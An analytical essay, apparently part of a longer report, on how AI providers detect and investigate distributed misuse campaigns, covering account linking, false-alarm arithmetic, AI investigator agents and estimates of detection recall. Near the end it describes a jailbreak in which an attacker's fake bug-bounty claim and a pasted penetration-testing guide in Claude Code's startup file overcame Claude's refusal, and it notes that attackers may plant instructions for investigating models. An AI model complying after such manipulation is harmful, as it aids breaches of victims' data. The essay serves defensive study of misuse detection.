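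Grouping by topic can also separate the parts of an attack, putting questions about a software flaw in one group and requests to sort stolen spreadsheets in another. And it can put thousands of unrelated people in the same group if they all ask about a flaw on the day its discoverers publish it.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that clusters transcripts from different users as they arrive and sends only the rare suspicious cluster to a stronger language model, which examines the transcripts together. The monitor caught distributed cyberattacks earlier and with higher recall than a comparable standard monitor, and added negligible delay for most traffic. It also caught jailbreaks that attackers had developed across several accounts. According to the paper, a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

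This is encouraging for detection at scale because the expensive model processes very little text. But showing that one attacker produced a set of similar transcripts requires evidence about the accounts.

### Linking accounts

Providers can look for payment details, network addresses, timing, tools and text that several accounts share. Any of these can link one attacker's accounts, but also the accounts of unrelated people.

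A shared payment card is fairly strong evidence that accounts belong to the same person, if only one person controls the card. But a whole department may use a company card, and a thief may pay with a stolen card whose owner also has an account with the provider. Network addresses are weaker evidence because everyone in an office or on a VPN may appear to have the same one. Residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home connections, can make an attacker appear to share an address with an innocent household.

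Timing can show that one account starts work whenever another stops. Timing is most useful after a ban, when the same work may reappear on a new account within hours. But unrelated accounts can also be active at the same times, because many people in one time zone keep similar hours and a newly published security flaw will bring many security teams online at once.

Shared tools help link accounts when an attacker has built the tools privately. An unusual set of instructions or a distinctive order of steps may appear in every account that runs the same software. Traces of public frameworks such as PentAGI are weaker evidence of a link because everyone who downloads the framework leaves them. Repeated text has the same problem. A private file path that appears in two accounts is good evidence that they are linked, but an instruction copied from a popular tutorial is almost worthless.

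Even rare coincidences produce many false links because there are so many pairs of accounts. A set of n accounts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 100,000 accounts in the earlier invented example form about five billion. A signal that wrongly matches one pair in a million would produce about 5,000 false links, while a campaign with three accounts has only three true links.

Requiring two signals to match greatly reduces false links if the signals are independent. If each wrongly matches one pair of accounts in 10,000, both will wrongly match one pair in 100 million, which leaves about 50 false links. But real signals are rarely independent. People who work in one office, for example, share an address, a timetable, a set of tools and often a client. Starting from an account that a monitor has already flagged also helps, because it leaves only 99,999 pairs to check. A signal that wrongly matches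 one pair in a million would then usually produce no false links.

One false link between two accounts can merge two large, unrelated groups, because software that links account A to B and B to C may treat all three as one attacker. A safer system would record the reason for each link and avoid basing a group on one weak link.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues write in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that splitting an attacker's requests into separate histories can let the attack through, while merging unrelated users can make harmless requests look harmful. When a provider could not reliably link an attacker's identities, none of the ten policies they tested stopped tasks split across those identities without blocking too many honest users. They conclude that providers need additional measures, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts.

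The result applies to systems that must allow or block each request before answering it. An investigator can wait for more evidence, such as a victim's report or a payment record, but waiting reduces the chance of stopping the attack.

### What the fake-account networks show

Anthropic's disclosures about rival developers secretly distilling Claude show that a provider can link accounts on a very large scale. In its September 2026 threat report, the company says it disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It attributes the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

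At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 850 per account. One group of nearly 5,000 accounts used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards to hide its origin. When Anthropic banned that group, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one.

Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts that belong to proxy networks. It then tries to attribute them to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. It also runs classifiers to detect extraction. If it suspects abuse, it can require users to verify their identity and ban those who don't.

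A campaign like this is probably much easier to find than a quiet intrusion. It needs an enormous number of answers to be worthwhile, so it has to run for weeks across many accounts. Alibaba's software also added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Monitors could use repeated text like this to link accounts that share no card, address or name.

An intruder may need only a few hundred exchanges, spread over varied tasks that resemble ordinary security work. Failing to link an account also matters more with an intruder. Anthropic could have failed to link 500 of Alibaba's 5,000 accounts and still known about the campaign and most of its size, but if it fails to link one of an intruder's three accounts, it may miss the one used for the break-in.

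However, monitors can't always rely on high traffic from individual accounts. Xiaomi's campaign sent more than 400,000 requests through over 1,500 accounts in 20 days, an average of about 13 per account per day. Like Moonshot's accounts, each could pass for an ordinary user's, so the features they shared were probably more informative than any single account's activity.

The same disclosures show how false links arise. Some of the fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several organisations were customers of the same proxy services. A rule that treated everyone on a proxy network as one actor would have merged three companies' campaigns. It could also have led monitors to blame Alibaba or Xiaomi for an attack planned by a DeepSeek customer, since DeepSeek was secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude.

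Anthropic's totals do not show how often it linked the wrong accounts.

### One campaign through every layer

Each layer may have little evidence of an intrusion. In a hypothetical case, an attacker wants a freight company's customer records and uses three accounts, each paid for with a different card, on a model that allows most security work. Account A is on the chat site, account B uses the API and account C uses a coding tool.

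| Layer | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Question about a published flaw: passes | Program to test for the flaw: just below the threshold | Sorting files: passes |
| Probe | Low score | Uncertain, so a larger model checks it and finds an honest test plausible | Low score |
| Session monitor | Nothing unusual | Flagged when the work moves from a test machine to the company's live server | Slight suspicion because the files contain customer records |
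| Summary | "Asked about a remote-access flaw" | "Tested a server for a remote-access flaw" | "Organised a freight company's records" |
| Topic cluster | With 400 others asking about the flaw | In the same cluster as A | With office workers organising files |
| Account linking | Shares an error message and a VPN address with B | Shares the server's name with C | Shares the server's name with B |

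The session monitor's flag on account B is the only strong lead. The summary of B doesn't help find the other accounts because it leaves out the server's name. Clustering groups A and B together, but with 399 unrelated accounts, and it puts C in a different cluster.

An automated search of the original text for the server's name finds account C, where the name appears in a file path. This is good evidence, since very few people would have a reason to mention that server. It could still mislead if B and C belonged to two members of the company's own security team.

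A search for the error message finds account A and account D, which belongs to a consultant who was investigating the same flaw for another client. The affected product prints that message for everyone, and the consultant happened to use the same VPN service as the attacker.

The software now has a group of four accounts, one of which belongs to the innocent consultant. The evidence connecting A to the attack is identical to the evidence connecting D. The provider would lose the start of the campaign if it dropped both, and would punish the consultant if it banned all four. To tell A and D apart, an investigator would have to read what each did next and check whether either had any connection to the freight company.

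## Automated investigation and the problem of false alarms

In the freight company example, the investigator has one innocent consultant to clear. A provider with millions of accounts could have tens of thousands of innocent users to clear, because the base rate of attacks is so low. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) analyses this problem for organisations that search their own logs for break-ins.

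Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records, so only about 20 records in a million are related to an intrusion. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught all 20 could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. He doubted that detectors could do this, and he thought that staff who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

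The formula for precision comes from counting the alarms. If a provider has N accounts with a base rate b, a monitor with recall r and false positive rate f flags N × b × r attackers and N × (1 − b) × f harmless accounts. Precision is the attackers' share of the total, and N cancels out:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, of which 100 belong to real campaigns. Its monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. An automated investigator then examines every flagged account, correctly confirming 90% of the flagged attackers and wrongly confirming 0.1% of the other flagged accounts.

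| Stage | Attackers' accounts | Harmless accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the monitor | 95 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| After the investigation | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

If the provider banned everyone the investigator confirmed, it would ban more innocent customers than attackers. To reach 95% precision, the investigator could wrongly confirm only four or five harmless accounts, or about 1 in 22,000 of those it examines. A monitor with perfect recall would raise precision only to 47%. Cutting the monitor's false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 90%, but only if the investigator's error rate did not rise on the harder cases that remained.

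The calculation assumes that the investigator doesn't repeat the monitor's errors. If a monitor flags a customer for writing an exploit and the investigator confirms the case for the same reason, the second stage costs money without adding evidence. The risk of this is especially high when a provider uses the same model for both stages and gives it the same text.

Waiting for repeated flags has the same weakness. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies the base-rate problem to users instead of log records, and analyses policies of waiting before responding to signals about them. Suppose the provider acted only on accounts that its monitor flagged on three separate days. If the flags were independent, about 86 attackers and ten harmless accounts would remain, a precision of 90% without any investigator. But a professional security tester does much the same work every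 day and would probably be flagged on all three. The investigator therefore needs evidence that the monitor did not use.

### The steps of an investigation

An automated investigator first chooses a case. It could start with accounts where the model seems to be working on someone's live server, since some attackers need only two or three hours. It could also treat strongly linked accounts as one case. It then searches the logs for what each account did before and after the flagged exchange.

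The investigator also has to consider rival explanations. Account B, which tested the freight company's server, could belong to an attacker, a tester the company hired, or an ordinary customer whose API key someone stole. A hired tester would probably stay within an agreed list of machines, stop after proving the flaw existed, and write a report on how to fix it. An attacker might copy the customer records and ask which were worth the most. If the key was stolen, the suspicious work might begin abruptly and be unrelated to the customer's usual projects.

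Evidence is useful to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose 60% of hired testers and 50% of attackers tell the model they have permission. The claim multiplies the odds of an honest test by only 1.2. If one in five attackers but only one in a thousand testers sorts copied records by resale value, that behaviour multiplies the odds of an attack by 200. These figures are invented, but GTG-1002's cover story shows why a claim of permission deserves little weight.

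The investigator needs to make the same comparison for each account it links to the case. It then judges intent from the whole sequence of work and writes up its evidence. A useful write-up cites the record behind each claim, separates observations from inferences, and lists what the investigator looked for but did not find. Another program or a person can then check it.

Knowing when to stop investigating an alert is hard. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks. They replayed logs from a four-day attack scenario and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, one at a time. The agents could search the surrounding logs before dismissing an alert or escalating it to a human analyst. All the agents used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model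 from April 2025.

The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. The best missed 40% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70%. Agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that there was no attack, though it may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. One design, which uses each search result to choose the next step, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record.

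Asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one design, the agent corrected 16 wrong decisions during review but reversed 79 right ones. It made most of these changes without any new evidence.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. The second challenges that verdict after seeing the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning. The third makes the decision or orders another search. AIDA may dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts.

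The third agent overturned 31 verdicts and was right each time. The challenger's value is less certain. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, removing it made no statistically significant difference to the combined score for precision and recall. The first agent alone also came fairly close to the full system's performance, so much of the improvement may have come from better searching rather than from the debate.

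AIDA's stopping rule suits a system in which people review the escalations. A wrong escalation wastes some of an analyst's time, while a wrong dismissal may let an attack continue, so AIDA requires more evidence to dismiss a case than to escalate it. If software also bans the accounts it confirms as malicious, a wrong confirmation can cut off a customer's business. An automated investigator would then need strong evidence for either verdict, and the option to leave a case open and keep watching. Open cases don't count as detections, so this caution would reduce recall somewhat.

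### How well AI agents investigate

AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1.2%. That is about 260 times the error rate that the worked example allows for 95% precision. The harmless alerts were fairly easy to classify, since 433 were successful logins to an email server. In a second scenario with different attacks, AIDA found 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two of 317 harmless ones.

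Amazon Web Services (AWS) tested its own investigating agent on cases that were harder to clear. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) took 129 patterns from AWS's past security cases and replayed variations of them in controlled cloud environments. Of the resulting 794 cases, 475 were attacks and 319 were harmless but looked suspicious enough to trigger an alert. The agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and wrongly confirmed 85 of the harmless cases (26.6%) as attacks. According to the paper, experienced human analysts working under time pressure typically detect 85–90% of attacks and wrongly confirm 20–30% of harmless cases. The human figures come from operational data rather than the same test, so the comparison is rough.

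The table applies each error rate to the 99,999 harmless accounts in the worked example.

| Investigator | Harmless cases wrongly confirmed or escalated | Harmless accounts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for 95% precision | 0.0045% | 4 or 5 |
| Worked example | 0.1% | about 100 |
| AIDA (Tsegai and colleagues) | 1.2% | about 1,170 |
| AWS's agent (Begimher and colleagues) | 26.6% | about 26,600 |

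These are illustrations, not forecasts, because the accounts a provider's monitor flags would differ from the cases in both tests. They do show that an agent can match human analysts and still be far too inaccurate to ban customers by itself at this base rate. Human analysts with the same error rates would have the same problem.

Begimher and colleagues also measured how deeply the agent investigated. To rule out "alert parroting", in which an agent rewords the alert and happens to reach the right verdict, they counted facts that the agent could have learned only by searching. In attack cases, it found about 42% of the facts of this kind that the experts expected. A correct verdict may be enough to respond to one alert, but a provider also wants to find the attacker's other accounts and victims, and an investigator that misses over half of the expected evidence could easily miss some of those.

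Some newer models have done better on small tests. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 80 harmless alerts in two test sets and identified 52 of 55 attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dismissed 27 of 30 harmless alerts in the smaller set. A perfect score on 80 cases is encouraging but weak evidence about rare errors. If an investigator's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 80 cases without an error rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 4%. To show a rate below 1 in 22,000 with the same confidence, a provider would need about 66,000 harmless cases with no wrong confirmations.

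Investigation is harder for AI agents when they must collect the evidence over several steps. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and gave agents 57 tables of its security logs. Each of the 589 test questions started from an alert and required the agent to find a related fact, such as the identifier of a compromised account. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer could earn part of a point if it contained a fact from an intermediate step. GPT-4o averaged 0.293, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606.

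Ready-made alerts made a large difference. In a separate test, GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.260 to 0.213 when the researchers removed the alerts and left only the raw logs. It rose to 0.459 when they left only the alerts, partly because they had built the questions from the alert tables.

Agents did very badly without a starting point. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to find the malicious events without any hints. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. No model came close to the researchers' minimum standard for unsupervised use, which was finding at least half of the malicious events for every type of attacker activity. An automated investigator therefore seems to depend heavily on monitors to tell it where to look.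 It may do well with a flagged account, but it is unlikely to find many unflagged attackers by searching the logs on its own.

Models also had gaps in the background skills that investigators need. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about malware and threat intelligence reports. A model had to choose every correct option and no others. Models answered 23–34% of the malware questions and 43–53% of the threat intelligence questions correctly, whereas guessing would have scored below 2% on both. The tested models were older than GPT-5 and Claude 4, however, so these scores are weak evidence about the models available in late 2026.

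More computing time does not reliably improve investigations. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash on hacking challenges and on investigations of a public set of security logs. With a larger budget, Claude and DeepSeek had clear room to improve at hacking, but budget predicted success less well in the investigations. Among the five designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the one that used the least text scored highest and the one that used the most scored lowest.

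A provider could probably afford to investigate every flagged account. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, which would be roughly $11,000 for the 100,000 accounts in the worked example. Reading months of long coding sessions would cost more, perhaps much more, but the likely number of false confirmations is a more serious obstacle.

### A provider's logs and a victim's logs

Most of these tests used the kind of logs a victim has, such as logins, network connections and programs run on a machine. A provider's records consist mostly of what users asked a model to do and how it replied, which makes some parts of an investigation easier. An investigator can rarely tell from a login record why someone logged in, but an attacker may tell the model exactly what a program is for. A provider can also see failed attempts, early drafts of malware and work on several victims, none of which would appear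 in one victim's logs.

Once an attacker copies an exploit out of a chat, the provider cannot see what happens to it. The provider can usually see more of what happens next in a coding agent's session, because the results of each command go back to the model.

The victim knows more than a provider does about what is normal in its own organisation. Its security staff can look up who owns a server, whether someone scheduled maintenance for that night and whether an employee works in the department they claim. Tsegai and colleagues note that some alerts remain ambiguous without this kind of information, and suggest giving their system access to account roles and maintenance records. A provider would need such information about thousands of organisations, most of which are not its customers.

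The attacker also writes much of the text that a provider's investigator reads. An attacker can add a fake contract or a friendly conversation with an imaginary client, or hide instructions to the investigating model in a file. Attackers can tamper with a victim's logs as well, but usually only after breaking in. A provider's investigator should therefore treat everything in a session as evidence, never as instructions. It should give more weight to things that are hard to fake, such as a long payment history or the output of a real server.

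High scores on network logs are therefore only moderate evidence that an agent could investigate a provider's customers, and low scores don't prove that it couldn't. The skills of searching, comparing explanations and stopping at the right time should transfer, but the error rates will probably differ.

### Legitimate security work

False alarms caused by professional security testers are likely to be the hardest to remove, because often only the client's permission distinguishes their work from an attack. Some testers hide from the client's security staff to see whether the staff notice them. Even asking the target may not settle the matter, since the person who answers may not know about the test.

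A low average error rate can hide a high error rate among testers. Suppose that 2,000 of the 99,999 harmless accounts in the worked example belong to testers, and that the investigator wrongly confirms 10% of them but only 0.01% of the other harmless accounts. It then confirms 200 testers, about ten other harmless accounts and 86 attackers, so its precision is 29%. Testers account for about 95% of the false alarms.

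Some behaviour helps distinguish honest testers from attackers. A tester may keep to a list of targets, use harmless test files and spend hours writing a report. Companies that reward outsiders for finding flaws often publish rules about which systems outsiders may test, and an investigator could check those rules. But attackers can copy these habits, and an honest tester may use the model only for the break-in and write the report elsewhere.

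The problem is milder with students and researchers. Many practise on machines built for the purpose, which an investigator can often recognise from their names or addresses. Using a public practice machine is good evidence of innocence, but a private one may look just like a company's server.

### Verified access

A provider can reduce these false alarms by identifying its security customers before they start work. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic directs high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do through its Cyber Verification Program, so that defenders can keep using its models. In December 2025, OpenAI announced plans for a trusted access programme that would give qualifying cyberdefence users different levels of access to its models' stronger capabilities. It was still deciding which capabilities to restrict.

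Such a programme could greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 testers join, and the investigator wrongly confirms only one in a thousand of them because it can identify them.

| | No verification | 1,800 testers verified |
|---|---|---|
| Verified testers wrongly confirmed | 0 | about 2 |
| Other testers wrongly confirmed | 200 | 20 |
| Other harmless accounts wrongly confirmed | about 10 | about 10 |
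| Attackers confirmed | about 86 | about 86 |
| Precision | 29% | 73% |

Precision more than doubles because of information that was not in the logs, with no improvement in the investigator's ability to read them.

Verification also makes it more likely that a flagged account that remains unverified belongs to an attacker. Before the programme, the flagged accounts doing this kind of work belonged to 95 attackers and 2,000 testers, so about 5% were attackers'. Afterwards, the unverified accounts belong to 95 attackers and 200 testers, so about 32% are attackers'. An investigator could reasonably become more suspicious of unverified accounts, but this would harm the 200 honest testers who remain, who might include students, freelancers and people who cannot easily prove where they work.

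Recall falls somewhat if attackers get into the programme. They might set up a front company, steal a verified customer's key or also work as real testers. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed rewards from two companies after extorting them might have had a convincing professional record. If five of the 95 flagged attackers get verified, and the investigator confirms only 10% of those five instead of 90%, the total number of attackers it confirms falls from about 86 to about 82.

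That loss seems small next to the gain in precision, but the count understates the harm. If verification also lifts the blocks on exploit writing and similar work, those five attackers can do more than the others. A stolen key from a large security firm would be especially useful to an attacker, because heavy and aggressive use would look normal for that account.

A provider can limit the damage by treating verification as evidence about a customer while still monitoring them. It could also ask the client for each job to confirm which systems the tester may attack. An investigator could then compare the targets in the logs with the approved list, and a thief who used the key against another company would stand out. Clients may object because many security tests are confidential, and the extra paperwork would push some testers towards models with fewer checks. OpenAI acknowledges that vetted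 access is not enough by itself, and that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses."

### Whether better models would solve the problem

Future models will probably make fewer mistakes. The best score on ExCyTIn-Bench was about twice GPT-4o's, and the models that wrote more valid database queries tended to score much higher. Searching the wrong table, misreading malware and overlooking a server name in a long session are failures of skill. Dismissing a case because one search found nothing also seems fixable, since AIDA rarely did so even with GPT-4.1.

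Anthropic has already automated another demanding security task, red-teaming its biological weapons classifiers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took 24 to 48 hours, while the human competition took weeks to months. But an automated investigator is harder to train and correct, because it may never learn whether a customer had permission, whereas a red-teaming system can find out whether its attack succeeded and try again if it didn't.

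Some errors come from limits in the evidence rather than from the investigator. Three attack alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' main test had log lines identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number. AIDA missed all three, out of seven misses in total. AWS's agent was worst at clearing harmless cases that involved suspicious files, where it had limited records of what happened on the machine. A better model could search the surrounding records more cleverly, but missing records would still limit it.

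A more capable investigator can sometimes fill such gaps. It might find a company's published testing rules, notice that a supposed client doesn't exist or recognise a forged contract. It could also ask the customer for proof. But attackers would have better models too, and could use them to invent more consistent cover stories. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more harmless records without a matching rise in intrusions. The spread of AI coding agents could similarly lower a provider's base rate of attacks, unless attacks grow just as quickly.

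The effect of missing information depends on how many attackers it makes indistinguishable from honest testers. Suppose a future investigator errs only when attackers and honest testers leave records that nobody could tell apart. Of the 95 flagged attackers in the worked example, five are in this ambiguous group, along with 50 testers. If the investigator confirms the whole group, it catches all 95 attackers but also confirms 50 innocent people, for a precision of 66%. If it dismisses the group, it confirms no innocent people and still catches 90 of the 100 attackers. If the ambiguous group contains 40 attackers instead of five, dismissing it reduces recall to 55%. Those 40 would probably include many of the most sophisticated attackers, since they have the most skill and the strongest reasons to imitate honest work.

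## What "a large majority" means when the total is unknown

The invented examples had exact recall figures because they started from a known number of attackers. A real provider knows only how many campaigns it has found. A provider that finds 40 in a year has a recall of 80% if there were 50 campaigns and 10% if there were 400, and it can't tell which from its list of cases.

"A large majority" has no agreed threshold. Anything over half is a majority, but most people would probably expect a large one to be at least 75% or 80%. The calculations below use 80%. A provider could reasonably choose another figure, as long as it chose before seeing its results.

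A provider can estimate how many campaigns it misses by planting fake ones, comparing its list of detected campaigns with someone else's, studying attacks that others found first, or searching old records again with a better detector.

### Planted campaigns

A provider can hire testers to run simulated attack campaigns through ordinary accounts, without advance notice to the people or software that investigate. Because the testers know how many campaigns they ran, the provider can measure recall as the share the system finds. If it finds 18 of 20, its measured recall is 90%.

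With so few campaigns, luck has a large effect on measured recall. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true recall rates that fit the result reasonably well. A system with true recall at the lower end of the range would do at least this well only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would do this badly or worse only 2.5% of the time.

| Planted campaigns found | Measured recall | 95% interval |
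|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78–97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82–95% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |

A provider that found 18 of 20 planted campaigns could not rule out a true recall of 70%. For the whole confidence interval to be above 80%, the system would have to find all 20, or at least 89 of 100. Even these intervals are too narrow if one team runs all the campaigns with the same tools, because the system will find nearly all or nearly none of them, depending on whether it recognises the tools.

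A larger test doesn't help if the testers behave differently from real attackers. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. One step replaces a claim about the real world with a claim about a test, and they note that this works only if the test's tasks and conditions represent real situations. They want developers to state that assumption so that others can challenge it. A provider makes the same assumption when it uses its recall on planted campaigns to estimate its recall on real ones.

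There are good reasons to doubt that test attacks are caught at the same rate as real ones. Testers can't lawfully break into a stranger's company, so they attack practice systems, which lack the real server names and stolen customer files that help an investigator link accounts. They usually have days or weeks, while a spy can wait for months. They may also be reluctant to pay with stolen cards or use other customers' keys.

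Measured recall also depends on the mix of attacks that testers plant. Suppose a system finds 95% of loud campaigns, which send many requests and use public tools, and 50% of quiet ones. If testers plant 80 loud campaigns and 20 quiet ones, the system finds 76 + 10 = 86 of 100 and passes an 80% threshold. But if 60% of real campaigns are quiet, its real recall is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%. A provider should publish recall separately for each type of campaign so readers can apply their own guess about the real mix.

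The Frontier Model Forum recommends writing detailed threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws exploited, the techniques, the stages and the likely damage, partly so that companies have realistic cases for testing their automated safety systems. Testers could base these scenarios on real campaigns whose records survive. But a provider will probably have improved its detectors using those same campaigns, so an exact replay would mostly test whether the detectors catch attacks they were already adjusted to catch. Testers would therefore need to change the tools, wording and order of steps. The Forum also warns that threat models become less useful without regular updates, because attackers keep trying new techniques.

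Planted campaigns are still the best of the four methods for a provider that wants an estimate of recall soon, because the provider can choose the sample size and knows which campaigns were planted. The estimate probably overstates recall against real attackers, and it applies only to the product surfaces where the testers ran their campaigns.

### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two lists. Biologists developed it to count wild animals, and researchers have since applied it to phishing sites and other hidden crime.

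Suppose a provider finds n₁ campaigns, outsiders such as security companies find n₂, and m campaigns are on both lists. If the two lists are independent, the provider should have found the same share of the outsiders' campaigns as of all N campaigns:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁n₂ / m

If the provider finds 40 campaigns, outsiders find 20, and 15 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 20 / 15, or about 53. The two lists contain 45 different campaigns, so about eight are on neither. The provider's estimated recall is 40 / 53.3 = 75%.

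That 75% is the share of the outsiders' campaigns that the provider had also found (15 of 20). The estimate is based on only 20 campaigns, so its 95% interval is about 51% to 91%.

The independence assumption is hard to meet because a careless attacker is easier for everyone to find. The next table shows a hypothetical year with 100 campaigns, in which the provider and the outsiders both find mostly loud ones.

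| | Loud | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All campaigns | 48 | 52 | 100 |
| Found by the provider | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Found by outsiders | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| On both lists | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The three figures in the formula are the same as before, so the estimated recall is again 75%, but the true recall is 40%. The two lists overlap heavily because both leave out nearly all the quiet campaigns, and under the formula a heavy overlap implies that few campaigns remain to be found.

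Sharing information creates a similar error. If the outsiders tell the provider about the five campaigns it missed, all 20 of their campaigns will be on its list and its estimated recall will rise to 100%. Each list should therefore record only what its owner found before hearing from the other. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement improves detection but makes its members' recall harder to estimate.

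Errors can also lower the estimate. A provider might call a campaign by one name while a security company knows it only by a network address, and nobody may realise that they are the same. If two of the 15 matches go unnoticed, the estimated recall falls from 75% to 65%. Dependence between the lists can also lower the estimate, if the outsiders concentrate on attacks that the provider is badly placed to see. With a third list, statisticians can model some of the dependence, but not attackers who appear on none of the three.

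Public incident databases are a poor second list. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), for example, covers an attack that had already been in the news. A database that draws on news will also contain the campaigns that providers announce themselves, so it is not independent. A better list would come from companies that investigate break-ins and can tell from an attacker's own files which model the attacker used.

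### Attacks that others found first

Outsiders found several such attacks in early 2026, which are examples of what providers may miss. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking criminal, or a very small group, broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. The attacker looked for login pages exposed to the internet and tried common passwords. AI-assisted scripts then decrypted and sorted the stolen settings, which held more passwords and details of the victims' networks. At several organisations, the attacker then copied complete databases of login credentials and targeted backup servers, a common step before ransomware.

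AWS came across the campaign on a server that hosted the attacker's malicious tools. The attacker had left AI-generated attack plans, victims' settings and source code there, unencrypted and open to the public. The files showed that the attacker used models from at least two commercial providers, which AWS does not name. In one case the attacker gave a model the complete internal layout of an active victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked for a plan to break into more of it.

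A request like that should be a strong lead for a monitor, although an authorised tester might send something similar. AWS says it shared technical indicators with "relevant partners", but not whether either provider had noticed the attacker, when the providers learned of the campaign or whether they banned anyone. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that analysts at Cyber and Ramen, a security blog, identified the models as DeepSeek, which planned the attacks, and Claude, which assessed victims' weaknesses. If that is right, the campaign should be included in the total when measuring Anthropic's recall, but it is unknown whether Anthropic detected it.

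A provider that missed this campaign would find it hard to exclude under a definition based on harm, because the attacker compromised 600 firewalls. The provider might otherwise call the campaign unsophisticated, since AWS rates the attacker's skill as low to medium and found that most attempts at anything beyond the simplest methods failed.

The other well-documented case is a series of break-ins at Mexican government agencies. According to Claims Journal (2026), the Israeli security startup Gambit Security was testing new ways to search for hackers' traces online when it found publicly available records of the attack, including long conversations with Claude. In its first account, published in late February 2026, Gambit said the attack began in December and lasted about a month. It published a technical report on April 10, by which time the end date had moved to mid-February, according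 to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026).

The recovered files are unusually detailed. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) lists 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands executed by AI across 34 sessions, an average of about 156 commands per session. Claude Code wrote exploits and helped the attacker move through the agencies' networks. The attacker ran the stolen data through OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and used its analysis to set new tasks for Claude.

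Claude refused at first. The attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, and Claude replied that instructions to delete logs and hide history were "red flags". The attacker then pasted a long penetration-testing guide into a file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session, and Claude then mostly complied. A monitor that followed up on refusals could have produced a good lead before the first break-in.

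It is less clear what the two providers knew. Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI said it had identified the attacker's attempts to misuse its models, that its tools had refused, and that it had banned the accounts and valued Gambit's outreach. Claims Journal gives no dates for the bans. Anthropic's statement suggests that Gambit's claims prompted its investigation, though a monitor could have flagged an account earlier. OpenAI could have identified the attempts before or after Gambit got in touch. Its claim that its tools refused conflicts with Gambit's account, in which ChatGPT advised the attacker on moving through networks and on the risk of detection.

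Both companies could say they detected the campaign, because they eventually banned the accounts. In an estimate of recall, though, the campaign counts as a hit only if they recognised the attack before Gambit told them about it. On the available evidence, it was probably a miss for Anthropic, and a serious one, since Gambit says the attacker took 150 gigabytes of government data.

Some of the victims dispute Gambit's account. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and Jalisco's state government denied a breach. Gambit also announced $61 million in funding with its research, so it had a reason to seek attention. However, the attacker's own records are stronger evidence than outsiders have for most campaigns that providers announce.

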